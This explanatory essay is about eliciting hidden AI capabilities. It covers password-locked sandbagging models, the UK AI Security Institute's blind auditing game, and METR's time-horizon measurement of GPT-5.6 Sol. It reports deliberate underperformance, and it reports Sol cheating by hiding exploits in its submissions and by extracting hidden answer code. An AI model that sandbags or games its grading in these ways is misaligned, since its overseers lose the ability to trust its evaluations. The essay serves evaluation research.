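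- Does every task have a solution? The evaluator can run a known solution through the scoring program or, for a small puzzle, search every possibility.
- Does a correct answer fit within the limit, together with all the working the prompt demands?
- Does the scoring program accept correct answers in an unexpected form, and does it reject wrong ones?
- Do the instructions ask for what the scoring rewards? A prompt that asks for the shortest solution should not go with a program that accepts any solution.
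- Does each control do what its description claims? A procedure that is supposed to leave the model only steps to follow should not leave it to search.
- Where do the failures begin? A wrong step, a refusal and an early stop have different causes, and the record should show how much of its budget the model used.
- How much does the score vary when nothing has changed? Without this figure, nobody can tell a small gain from luck.
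- Can a person or program known to have the ability pass in the same set-up?

Published tests often fall short of this standard. In its latest reviews of AI benchmarks, Epoch verified one, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge four others (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Failing one of these checks can be enough reason to discard a result, as with the impossible river crossings. But a test can pass most of them and still have little power. Meta's test did, even though its randomly generated programs all had known solutions.

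## Recovering abilities that researchers hid on purpose

Meta's low scores on software attacks came from a method with almost no power, but evaluators could not have learned this from the scores alone. Password-locked models let them estimate a method's power before they rely on it. Such a model does a task well only when its prompt contains a set string, and badly otherwise. Researchers measure the model's full ability with the password, and an elicitor who doesn't have it tries to reach the same score by other means. The gap between the two scores is how much the elicitor missed, which an ordinary evaluation can't measure.

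### How researchers hide an ability

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced password-locking in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They collected answers to the same problems from a strong model and a weak one. They then trained the strong model to give its own answer when a password appeared before and after the problem, and to imitate the weak model's answer otherwise. The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most training examples with weak answers included a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", presumably so that other odd sentences would not unlock the model.

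The locked model copies the mistakes of a real weaker model instead of refusing or writing nonsense, so someone without the password might easily conclude that it lacks the ability. The password gives no information about how to do the task, so a high score with it shows that the ability is still there. The Glasgow physicists had no such assurance about the piece of sapphire that Checkhov left them.

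### The first stress test

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models with about seven billion parameters, small even in 2024, and tried to unlock them by fine-tuning. In one approach, they trained the model on good answers. In the other, they had none to give it, so they let the model write its own and rewarded the correct ones. In one version of the second approach, the model wrote 640 answers, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated the cycle 50 times.

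| Task | Training on good answers | Rewarding correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Often one example recovered most of the ability | Recovered most of it |
| Mathematics problems | Often one example recovered most of the ability | Failed when the model had learned to imitate a very weak one |
| Explaining mistakes in code | A few examples recovered much of it, but no number recovered all | Recovered most of it |
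| Multiple-choice questions | Took a few hundred examples | – |

Training with rewards failed in mathematics because the locked model was imitating a weak model that was very bad at it, and so hardly ever produced a correct answer to reward. When the researchers instead trained locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama but often fell well short of their hidden ability, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic had fine-tuned Claude 3 on answers from an earlier Claude when testing it for dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking. Low scores after such training are weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than they seem.

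Unlocking one kind of problem usually unlocked others. Training on examples from one area of mathematics restored performance in the rest, even when each area had its own password, though on multiple-choice questions the effect varied by subject. This supports one step in Redwood Research's argument, that training on some dangerous tasks removes underperformance on others. But these models hid all their abilities by much the same simple rule, and a model that sandbagged on a single task might not follow such a rule.

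### A harder lock and a changed ranking

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with methods that don't change the model's parameters. With these methods, evaluators can put worked examples in the prompt, or prefill the answer by writing its first words and letting the model continue. They can also use activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity to push it towards a certain behaviour.

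Hofstätter and colleagues also built a stronger lock with circuit-breaking, a kind of training that here disrupts the model's internal activity whenever the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions about weapons of mass destruction, examples and prefilled answers recovered the ability from both kinds of locked model, while steering failed. On programming problems, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's ability. Training it to stop refusing requests was enough, even without examples of good code. The researchers concluded that evaluators should fine-tune models whenever possible.

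Such comparisons are hard even when the right answer is known. An earlier version of *The Elicitation Game* had reported that steering did work on multiple-choice questions. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on models of the same two designs, and the ranking changed again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the model Mistral before (base) and after (instruct) it was trained to follow instructions.

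| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled answer | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Random noise added to the parameters | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |

Guessing among four options would score 25%. On the ordinary password-locked models, fine-tuning did far worse than showing the model five examples. Its results were also erratic. For the base version, scores after full fine-tuning had a spread of about 17 points across five runs. One likely reason is that Niyigaba and colleagues trained on only a few examples, while multiple-choice questions had needed a few hundred in 2024. Fine-tuning can therefore be a strong method or a weak one, and an estimate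 of its power with one amount of training doesn't carry over to another.

Success with one model doesn't guarantee success with another, either. Niyigaba and colleagues also told several unlocked models to underperform and then tried to undo the effect. Adding five worked examples raised Qwen3-32B's score on one set of questions from 27% to 73%, but lowered a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model's score from 24% to 16%.

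Their own method compares the model's internal activity when it answers honestly with its activity when it underperforms. It then trains only the attention heads (components that carry information between parts of a text) whose links with related heads weaken most when the model underperforms. The method scored between 52% and 57% on three of the locked models and 39% on the circuit-broken instruct model, the best result of any method on that model.

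### From recoveries to a value for power

Experiments like these can provide an independent estimate of the power d. Suppose an evaluator tries a method on ten locked models and recovers the hidden ability every time. That doesn't prove the method always works, because if d were 74%, ten successes in a row would still happen about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The 95% lower bound on d is therefore 74%. A smaller d is possible, but it would make ten successes in a row even less likely.

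The evaluator now uses the same method on a new model and finds nothing. With the earlier prior of 0.3 and the cautious value of d, the probability that the model has the ability anyway is

0.3 × 0.26 / (0.3 × 0.26 + 0.7) ≈ 10%

Other records would give these values:

| Hidden abilities recovered | 95% lower bound on d | Probability of the ability after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 22% | 25% |
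| 9 of 10 | 61% | 14% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% | 10% |
| 30 of 30 | 90% | 4% |
| 126 of 126 | 98% | 1% |

Small trials leave a lot of doubt even when they go perfectly. A method would need 126 recoveries without a miss before its failure to find an ability could lower the probability that a model has it from 30% to 1%. The experiments so far are much smaller. In the tests by Niyigaba and colleagues, a prefilled answer lifted three of four locked models well above guessing. If those count as recoveries, the lower bound on the recovery rate is about 25%, and a failure would lower the probability only from 30% to 24%.

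The evaluator also has to decide in advance what counts as a recovery, for instance reaching 90% of the score the model gets with the password. Otherwise, partial recoveries, such as those for explaining mistakes in code, could be counted as either successes or failures. The trials also need to differ from one another, because testing ten copies of one model with ten different passwords would be close to repeating a single trial ten times.

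Testing the method on more locked models can't fix a mismatch between the planted abilities and the real one. Collins raised the same objection to using electrical pulses as stand-ins for gravity waves. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the real ability, if present, resembles the planted ones, and that the method can't detect it otherwise. The lower bound on d then falls from 74% to 52%, and a failure to find the ability leaves a 17% chance that it is there. Even if thousands of trials had shown that the method never misses a planted ability, that chance would still be 11%.

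### How well planted abilities resemble natural ones

Several results suggest that planted abilities are too easy to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues hid abilities by fine-tuning models that had already learned the task, and fine-tuning often changes a model only superficially. To test whether this mattered, they trained very small models (18 million parameters) to apply chains of simple functions to numbers. Some models learned the task before being trained to hide the ability, while others were trained to hide it from the start. The second group needed two to four times as many examples to recover the ability, but the number was still small.

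More surprisingly, training a locked model on a few of the *weak* model's answers also raised its score slightly on two of the four main tasks. Those answers should not have taught it to do better than it already did, so the training seems to have weakened the lock by disturbing it. In the small models, this happened only when the researchers had added the lock after the initial training, although they call that finding preliminary.

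Locks of this kind are now also a recognised problem for methods that look inside a model. Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues (2026) found in *The Model Organism Lottery* that how easily such methods uncover a planted behaviour depends strongly on how researchers trained it in. Models trained to have a trait that researchers want to study are called "model organisms", and Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* argues for more natural ones.

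Some evidence, however, suggests that easy recovery isn't limited to models locked with a password. Greenblatt and colleagues replaced the password with a change of setting, so that a model did well on mathematics in English and badly on the same problems in Spanish with different notation. A few examples unlocked these models just as easily. Abilities that nobody hid can also be easy to bring out. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the gap between an ordinary model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training a few thousand to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

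But researchers can run that kind of study only on natural abilities that someone has already brought out. The sample would leave out any that every attempt had failed to bring out, and those are the ones safety evaluators most need to know about.

Natural abilities may also be less reliable than planted ones. A locked model does badly without the password and well with it, while ordinary models are less consistent. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) finds that a model that gets a question wrong in its original wording will often get it right in at least one paraphrase, and that the difference tends to be largest for models of middling ability. Some of those successes will be luck, since ten independent guesses among four options include a right one 94% of the time. Still, an ability like this has no single prompt that reliably reveals it, so an evaluator who tries only one wording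 could easily miss it.

Other abilities may need a strategy that the model rarely uses. Before locking their models, Greenblatt and colleagues usually trained a copy to do the task well, then trained the locked model to imitate that copy. The good performance was therefore recently learned and easy to draw out. The weak model had also learned to imitate the strong one, so it produced some attempts worth rewarding. A model that had never tried the right approach to a problem might produce none, as happened in mathematics. The researchers conclude that their results are more informative about deliberate hiding than about ordinary failures of elicitation.

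A password-locked model follows a simple rule and has nothing to gain from hiding its abilities, unlike a model that hides them for its own reasons. After the UK AI Security Institute's blind test of evaluators, Taylor, Black and colleagues warned in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag because of goals they have developed.

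Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argue that if a few rounds of prompting can recover what a test model hides, the success shows that it was poorly hidden and gives little evidence about future models. They built a test model that reports the easy flaws in a piece of code but withholds flaws that a weaker overseer would miss. The researchers know it can find the withheld flaws because it identifies them in its private reasoning. Nearly all the methods they tried failed to make it report these flaws, including some that had worked on older designs, though longer training eventually succeeded.

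As Finke and colleagues acknowledge, even this model follows a policy that its makers taught it and doesn't scheme towards some larger end. But it is a better surrogate than a plain password lock because it resists short fine-tuning, as a real hidden ability might. Drever adapted his test pulses in much the same way. If a method recovers ten of ten ordinary planted abilities but two of ten that resist short fine-tuning, it has two quite different values of d, and the evaluator has to say which applies to the model being tested.

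### Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it

Researchers can use a locked model's password to check what the model could do before any fine-tuning. Natural abilities have no password, so fine-tuning may have taught the model an ability instead of revealing it, which is the doubt Harding and Sharadin raised.

The same question arises in a simpler form with prompts. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model possesses an ability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out, one that doesn't itself supply the ability. Asking a model to translate French words as a professional translator would is reasonable, since the request contains almost no information about French. Pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not, because it supplies a great deal of that information. Several recent studies apply this idea to fine-tuning by measuring how much outside information the model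 needed.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures how much information must be added to a model for it to reach a given score, using the length of the shortest program that gets it there. Any prompt, training examples or parameter changes in the program count towards its length. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the models tested scored at most 29.6% before any adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the largest of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Little mathematics fits into 545 bytes, so the model must already have contained nearly everything it needed.

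They also tried to adapt a smaller version, Olmo3-7B, before any training, when its parameters were still random numbers. The best score was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% after its main training on large amounts of text. An evaluator can run a similar control by giving the same fine-tuning to a model known to lack the ability. If that model also learns the task, both models may have learned it from the fine-tuning data. If it doesn't, the difference must come from the model being evaluated, though that model might just learn faster rather than already have the ability.

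*Excess description length*, a measure from Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, tracks the training as it happens. Before the model trains on each example, one records how surprising it finds the correct answer. If it gives that answer probability P, the surprise is −log₂ P bits, so an even guess between yes and no costs one bit. Then one subtracts what the same number of fresh examples would cost after training:

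excess description length = total surprise at the training answers, each on first sight − number of examples × average surprise at a new answer after training

Suppose three models each train on 100 yes-or-no questions. All start by guessing, which gives a loss of one bit per answer. After three examples, the first model gives the right answer a probability of 93%, which lowers its loss to 0.1 bits per answer. The second needs 80 examples to reach the same level. The third trains on answers chosen by coin toss, so it never gets better at new questions.

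| | Surprise during training | Cost of 100 new answers | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches on after 3 examples | 12.7 bits | 10 bits | 2.7 bits |
| Catches on after 80 examples | 82 bits | 10 bits | 72 bits |
| Random answers | 100 bits | 100 bits | 0 bits |

The first two models end up equally good, so comparing only their scores before and after training would show no difference. The excess shows that the second took in far more information. Donoway and colleagues interpret a small total for a large improvement as a sign that the training revealed an ability, and a large total as a sign that it taught one. When training reveals an ability, the information gained per example falls steadily, whereas when it teaches one, the gain can rise for a while first as the model learns to combine the parts of the task.

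A companion study, *Bits That Count* (2026), applied the measure to arithmetic, reading, science questions and other tasks. When a model already had an ability, a few bits from a single example were often enough to unlock much of its best performance. Teaching a new ability took orders of magnitude more. Donoway and colleagues also calibrated the measure on cases where they knew the answer. They report that after they taught a model a skill such as multiplication, a task that had seemed to require teaching seemed to require only revealing an existing ability, and the information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

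The measure doesn't sharply separate existing abilities from new ones. Donoway and colleagues report that when they trained only a small set of parameters, performance began to suffer once each parameter had to absorb about 0.01 to 0.1 bits if the ability was already there, and more than one bit if it was new. They describe these thresholds as observations that no settled theory explains. Vergara-Browne and colleagues likewise see no principled length at which a program stops merely prompting a model to use what it already knows. In intermediate cases, there may be no fact about whether the model already had the ability, since it can know most parts of a task and lack one.

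A short program or a small excess description length is again good evidence that the model already had the ability, but a large value on either measure may mean only that the researchers didn't find the easy way to bring it out. Vergara-Browne and colleagues can prove that an ability is easy to reach by finding a short program, but there is no general way to calculate whether a shorter one exists. Excess description length depends on the training method, and a poor method could need many examples to bring out something the model already had.

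This problem is worse for a model that has learned to withhold an ability even after some fine-tuning, like the one Finke and colleagues built. Such a model would need a lot of training before it performed well, so by this measure its hidden ability would probably look like a new one. If the fine-tuning fails altogether, there is no improvement to measure, so the method can't show whether the ability is absent.

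As with harnesses, whether training recovered an ability or taught a new one hardly matters when users could do the training themselves. A developer considering publishing a model's parameters should count it as a risk if one example and a few minutes of training would make the model dangerous. The developer then needs to know how much that training would cost. The distinction matters more when people can only send prompts to a model on the developer's own servers, or when the concern is what the model will do by itself. An evaluator who has taught the model something new will overstate those risks, while one who dismisses a success as teaching may overlook an ability that the right prompt could have drawn out.

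## A blind test of evaluators by the UK AI Security Institute

Researchers who unlock a password-locked model know beforehand that it has hidden abilities, but an evaluator ordinarily doesn't know whether a model has any. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether evaluators could detect such abilities, and Taylor and colleagues published the results that December. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. A second team, which wasn't told which models these were, had to identify them and the tasks affected. Like LIGO's blind injections, the exercise tested the analysts' judgement as well as their methods. Because the other three models performed normally, it also showed how often the analysts raised a false alarm.

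### The rules of the game

Each team had three or four members. Most worked at the institute, and two of the preparers came from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. The preparers chose five kinds of task: common-sense reasoning, programming, science questions written by experts, hacking puzzles, and tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. A model counted as underperforming if it scored at least ten percentage points higher with its password on at least one task, by a margin too large to attribute to chance. The password could not contain any help with the task.

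The testers received the five models and their scores. They were not allowed to compare the models with one another or try to identify the published model each came from, because the evaluator of a real model usually has only that model to examine. They could compare each one with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model they knew to be harmless.

In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models on up to sixteen worked examples from a stronger model. They got no feedback between the phases. To win, they had to put the probability of underperformance at 90% or more for both underperforming models and at 50% or less for every harmless one. A referee enforced the rules and scored how clearly the evidence supported each accusation, with a minimum of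 four out of seven required.

The teams had already practised on five easier models. In 40 person-hours, the testers identified one of the two underperforming models and flagged none of the harmless ones.

### What the testers concluded

The table gives the testers' overall probability that each model in the final game was underperforming.

| Model | What it was | After the first phase | After the second phase |
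|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforming on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperforming on hacking puzzles only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The evaluators classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase (Oak) and two in the second (Cedar and Maple). Their first report described Cedar as "the only model that should be deployed". Their correct verdict on Oak was partly luck. They were 92% sure it was underperforming on the reasoning tasks, although by the game's definition it was not, and only 75% sure it was underperforming on the hacking puzzles.

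Someone who called every model harmless would have got three right. But five models are too few to show that the testers' methods were worse than guessing, since a person tossing a coin for each model would get at most one right about 19% of the time. Taylor and colleagues also think the testers probably exaggerated their probabilities, because only extreme answers could win. The game is more useful for showing how particular methods went wrong.

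In the first phase the testers relied mostly on prompts. They expected changing the prompt to help an underperforming model much more than a harmless one. But the harmless models often improved as much or more, sometimes with prompts unrelated to the task, and Cedar improved less than the reference model. The testers were mistaking ordinary under-elicitation for concealment.

Reading transcripts also misled the testers. Yew was a copy of the reference model, padded to look larger. The testers expected a model of that size to be more capable, so they found its mistakes suspicious. Baobab got 49.9% of the science questions right, and an AI system helping to analyse the transcripts suggested that Baobab had aimed for a score neither suspiciously weak nor suspiciously strong. A suspicious reader could explain almost any score that way. Collins described physicists who judged a detector by whether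 it gave the result they expected, and the testers judged models in much the same way.

The best evidence in the first phase came from probes, simple classifiers trained to recognise signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes gave high readings for Cedar on many tasks. The testers had calibrated them by telling each model to underperform and checking that the readings rose as its score fell. This check exposed a faulty probe on Oak, which the testers rightly ignored. But they remained unsure what the other probes were detecting, and they gave the readings for Cedar little weight. Their caution was reasonable, because a model that underperforms on instruction may differ internally from one trained to underperform.

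### What one worked example did

The testers took a single transcript of a stronger model solving a problem that the tested model had struggled with. They trained the tested model on it repeatedly and kept the version that scored highest. This always raised Cedar's score above what it got with its password, and the testers changed their minds about the model.

The evaluators ran out of time before they could train any model on the tasks that involved tools, which included the hacking puzzles, and they never trained Yew at all. They trained Oak on reasoning and programming, but neither improved its score on the hacking puzzles. They therefore lowered their probability that Oak was underperforming there from 75% to 45%, which reversed their only correct verdict from the first phase. Redwood Research had described this kind of failure in its example of a model that sandbags only on collusion.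 Because Oak held back only on the hacking puzzles, training it on other tasks did not remove the underperformance. Cedar held back broadly, and one science example raised its hacking score by 17 points.

After the game, the researchers trained Oak on a single hacking example, and its score rose by about 35 points. Taylor and colleagues believe this result would have persuaded the testers. The result is good evidence that the training works on such a model, but weaker evidence about what the testers would have concluded, because everyone knew the answer by then.

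Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not restore any of their performance, although it had worked on locked models in *The Elicitation Game*. Taylor and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers often trained models on material much closer to the tasks they were testing. Evaluators who report fine-tuning a model therefore tell readers little about how strong the attempt was unless they also describe the training examples.

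### Restoring performance and detecting concealment

Training sometimes also raised the harmless models' scores. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions. The reference model gained 10 points on some of the reasoning tasks, and gained as much on them when the training example came from programming. In tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always replied the same way and a model could succeed by repeating the moves it had been shown.

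An evaluator doesn't need to know why a model scored low to restore its performance, since the same training may fix concealment, a bad habit or a misunderstood format. To detect concealment, the evaluator has to tell these causes apart, but a higher score after training is compatible with all of them.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 models are sandbagging, and that training on one example greatly improves the performance of all 50 but also of a fifth of the other 950. Then 240 models improve, and only 50 of them, or 21%, were sandbagging. An evaluator who accused every model that improved would be wrong about four times in five. But if the gains are real, the evaluator would have a better estimate of what all 240 can do.

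The size of the rise is not a reliable measure of how much a model concealed either. Oak gained about 35 points on the hacking puzzles, almost three times the 13 its password unlocked. The other 22 must have come from ordinary under-elicitation or from something the example taught it.

How an evaluator should respond to a rise in score depends on the question. To estimate what people could get from the model by training it, the evaluator should use the higher score, after checking it on problems unlike the example and doing a fresh run to allow for having kept the best of several versions. To judge whether the model was hiding something, the evaluator should investigate further, and could start by giving the same training to similar models that are known to be harmless. In both cases the rise casts doubt on the model's other scores, because whatever held it back on one task may be holding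 it back elsewhere. The evaluator should then train the model on those other tasks directly because, as Oak shows, the effect of training on one task may not spread to others.

The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* gives a reason to keep trying to detect sandbagging even if training removes it. A model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways too, and restoring its score on one test would not fix that.

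Two of the researchers have since questioned the game's distinction between sandbagging and harmless under-elicitation. Taylor and Bloom, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging [paper]*, write that password-locking is "not structurally different" from harmless under-elicitation, since in both cases the model does better in some circumstance. Some people in the game were briefly confused about the distinction too, mistakenly thinking that a model could no longer count as harmless if the testers found a prompt that raised its score by more than ten points.

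Taylor and Bloom would now change the design in one of two ways. The preparers could train the harmless models to their best performance before handing them over. The game would then be about underperformance of any kind, but real models come with no guarantee that they have been trained this way. Alternatively, the rules could require the underperforming models to have some conception of themselves as doing badly on purpose. If purpose separates sandbagging from ordinary under-elicitation, an evaluator cannot tell from scores alone which one they have found, and would need evidence from the model's reasoning, internal activity or training history.

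### Proving that an ability is gone

Under one rule, no harmless model could score more than five points below the model it came from on any task in the game. Taylor and colleagues explain that they would not have needed this rule if anyone could reliably verify that a model had really lost an ability. If a harmless model's score had dropped by 20 points during its preparation, the model might have lost the ability, or it might have learned to do badly only in certain circumstances. In the second case, it would not have been harmless by the game's definition.

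Even the preparers, who had trained these models themselves, could not have been certain of everything the models could do. They could prove that Cedar and Oak had an ability by typing in the password. No test gives equivalent proof that an ability is absent, so they kept the losses small instead. When Baobab and Maple lost about ten points on the hacking puzzles, the preparers left those combinations of model and task out of the game.

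The answer key therefore depended partly on a convention. The rule kept each harmless model close to its original, but the original might already have been under-elicited. Taylor and colleagues think this may explain some of the false alarms. Taylor and Bloom add that preparation might have taught a model more about a task while also giving it a habit that lowered its score. The score could then drop by little enough to satisfy the rule, and training that broke the habit would still raise it a lot.

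Researchers who deliberately remove knowledge from a model, which they call unlearning, have the same difficulty. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that current tests can show that removal has failed but not that it has succeeded. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), researchers retrained models that seemed to have forgotten material on biology and cybersecurity. A modest amount of retraining restored 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy for two of the removal methods. A model that resists retraining has not necessarily lost only that material, because the removal may have damaged its general abilities.

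*Position* (2026) proposes comparing the model with a reference model retrained without the material in question. If harmless fine-tuning brings the knowledge back in the first model but not in the reference, the first model still had it in some form. But such a reference seldom exists, and having one does not solve every problem. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) reports an experiment with 45 cases, each with a retrained reference. The reference met fixed pass marks for successful forgetting in only one case. A test that ranked models relative to a common base accepted the reference in 44 cases and rejected the model that still had the knowledge in all 45, but it detected one kind of suppressed knowledge in only 35.

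### How far the results carry

Taylor and colleagues say the game cannot be used to estimate detection rates. It used ten models, including those in the practice round, and one team of testers, who could not play again once they had seen the answers. Both underperforming models in the final game were derived from Llama 3.3 70B, so they were hardly independent trials. Even if they had been, two recoveries in two trials would put the 95% lower bound on the method's power at only 22%. All the tasks had clear right answers, unlike much of the research work that developers may want to test.

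The testers were also short of time. Taylor and Bloom say that they were rushed even before the game began and could not work out which methods deserved the most effort. They would have preferred several teams of testers to one team that gained new methods halfway through.

It is harder to say which way the artificial locks biased the result. The game probably makes removal look easier than it would be with a real sandbagger. If the locks are easier to undo than natural concealment, the success of a single example may not carry over. The game may also make detection look harder, because the preparers trained the underperformance in directly and the models never had to decide when to hold back. A model that made that decision itself might have to reason about it in writing, where evaluators could read it. Taylor and Bloom list more ways the set-up favoured the preparers than ways it favoured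 the testers.

Follow-up work suggests that the kind of training matters a great deal. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding good answers failed to restore the abilities of some deliberately locked models, while training on correct examples restored them quickly. But the AI Security Institute points out that examples of perfect performance are hard to produce for messy, open-ended tasks, and that outside testers often cannot train a model at all.

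Training a model on answers worse than its own can lower its performance. Finke and colleagues, who built a test model to resist elicitation, ran the same elicitation methods on the ordinary model it came from, which was not hiding any ability. The ordinary model found 71% of the harder flaws in a set of programs at first, but only 24% to 32% after brief training on a weaker model's answers. An evaluator who saw only the later score would have greatly underestimated the model's ability.

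One obvious way to detect sandbagging is to ask the model. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked several models eleven yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. An unmodified Llama 3.3 70B falsely admitted to sandbagging on three, and Llama 3.1 8B, the game's trusted reference, did so on six. An admission is therefore weak evidence unless the evaluator knows how often models that aren't sandbagging say they are.

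In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured that rate by training a small add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned, and attaching it to Cedar and Oak. The two models reported something like sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for models with other hidden behaviours that were not sandbagging. This difference is some evidence of sandbagging, where the testers had found little they could trust, but neither model described what it was actually doing. Shenoy and colleagues also knew which models were underperforming, and they included sandbagging in the add-on's training after finding that this improved the result on these two. The testers in the game had no such help, and only another blind game, with new models, could show whether the add-on would have changed their verdicts.

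## METR's unsettled measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to estimate how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model had passed some of METR's longest tasks by cheating, so its scores could be too high, whereas the AI Security Institute's testers had to explain scores that looked too low. METR's estimate was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating, and it trusted none of these figures.

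### OpenAI's o1 in 2024

In September 2024, METR had also been unable to settle what two OpenAI models could do, but that time the doubt was about their failures. It tested o1-preview and o1-mini, early models trained to reason at length before answering. They did no better than the best public model METR had already evaluated, but METR could not confidently set an upper limit on their abilities. Small changes to the harness had raised their scores substantially, many of the remaining failures looked fixable, and the models seemed to reason and plan better than their scores suggested. METR had about ten days of access, which was not enough to find out how much better they could do.

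Spurious failures can leave a wide range of possible scores. Suppose a model passes 30 of 100 runs, and evaluators judge 50 of the 70 failures to be spurious. The model would pass 55 runs if fixes rescued half of those 50, and 80 if they rescued all of them. One person involved in the evaluation estimated that, with earlier models, a little work had fixed about half of the failures METR called spurious. Separating spurious failures from real ones, as METR's 2024 guidelines recommend, gave METR reason to think GPT-5.6 Sol's score was too low, but could not show what the correct score was.

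### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon. METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. It then runs the model on every task and fits a curve to the results, on the assumption that longer tasks are harder:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. If a model has a horizon of two hours and b is 1, its predicted chance of success is 67% on a one-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task.

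The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the model works, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It also averages over tasks of very uneven difficulty. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

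The method is weakest for long tasks. Of the 228 tasks in the set METR used for Sol, 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. Cotra (2026), a member of METR's staff, described the set in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already passed most of it. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

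If a model passes most of the longest tasks, its horizon lies beyond them, and METR can only estimate it by extending the curve. Suppose a model passes 80% of one-hour tasks and 60% of 16-hour tasks. The extended curve reaches 50% at about 50 hours. If the model passed 70% of the 16-hour tasks instead, the curve would reach 50% at about 1,250 hours. In a set with 31 long tasks, ten percentage points is about three tasks.

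### Three answers from the same runs

METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to get information about the tests used to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with ReAct, a simple harness in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools.

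| Treatment of the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval | Assumption about the model's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | It could not have done these tasks honestly |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | It would have done as well on these runs as on comparable honest ones |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | – | It could have done these tasks honestly |

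The choice of how to count cheating matters so much because the horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to one half. Suppose a model makes 60 runs at long tasks, of which 15 are honest successes, 20 are honest failures and 25 involve cheating. Its success rate is 25% if METR counts the cheating runs as failures, 43% if it discards them and 67% if it counts them as successes. The first two figures put the horizon below the length of these tasks. The third puts it above, and METR may lack the longer tasks needed to measure how far above.

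Discarding the runs in which Sol cheated left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The remaining runs may also be unrepresentative. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents routinely turning to deceptive or forbidden actions when a task was hard. If Sol cheated mostly when it was stuck, the remaining runs overstate how well it would have done without cheating in the discarded ones, and the estimate of 71 hours is too high.

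The usual rule can err in the other direction, because a model may take a shortcut to save time even when it could have done the work. The interval from 5 to 40 hours accounts for chance in which tasks METR used and how the runs turned out, but not for choosing the wrong row of the table.

Deciding which runs count as cheating also takes judgement. METR flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual reading, and several people then review them. Any cheating they miss counts as a success under all three treatments. METR also believes that the harness prompts and the exact wording of a task can change how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might have got different figures from the same model.

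### How cheating changes the value of a result

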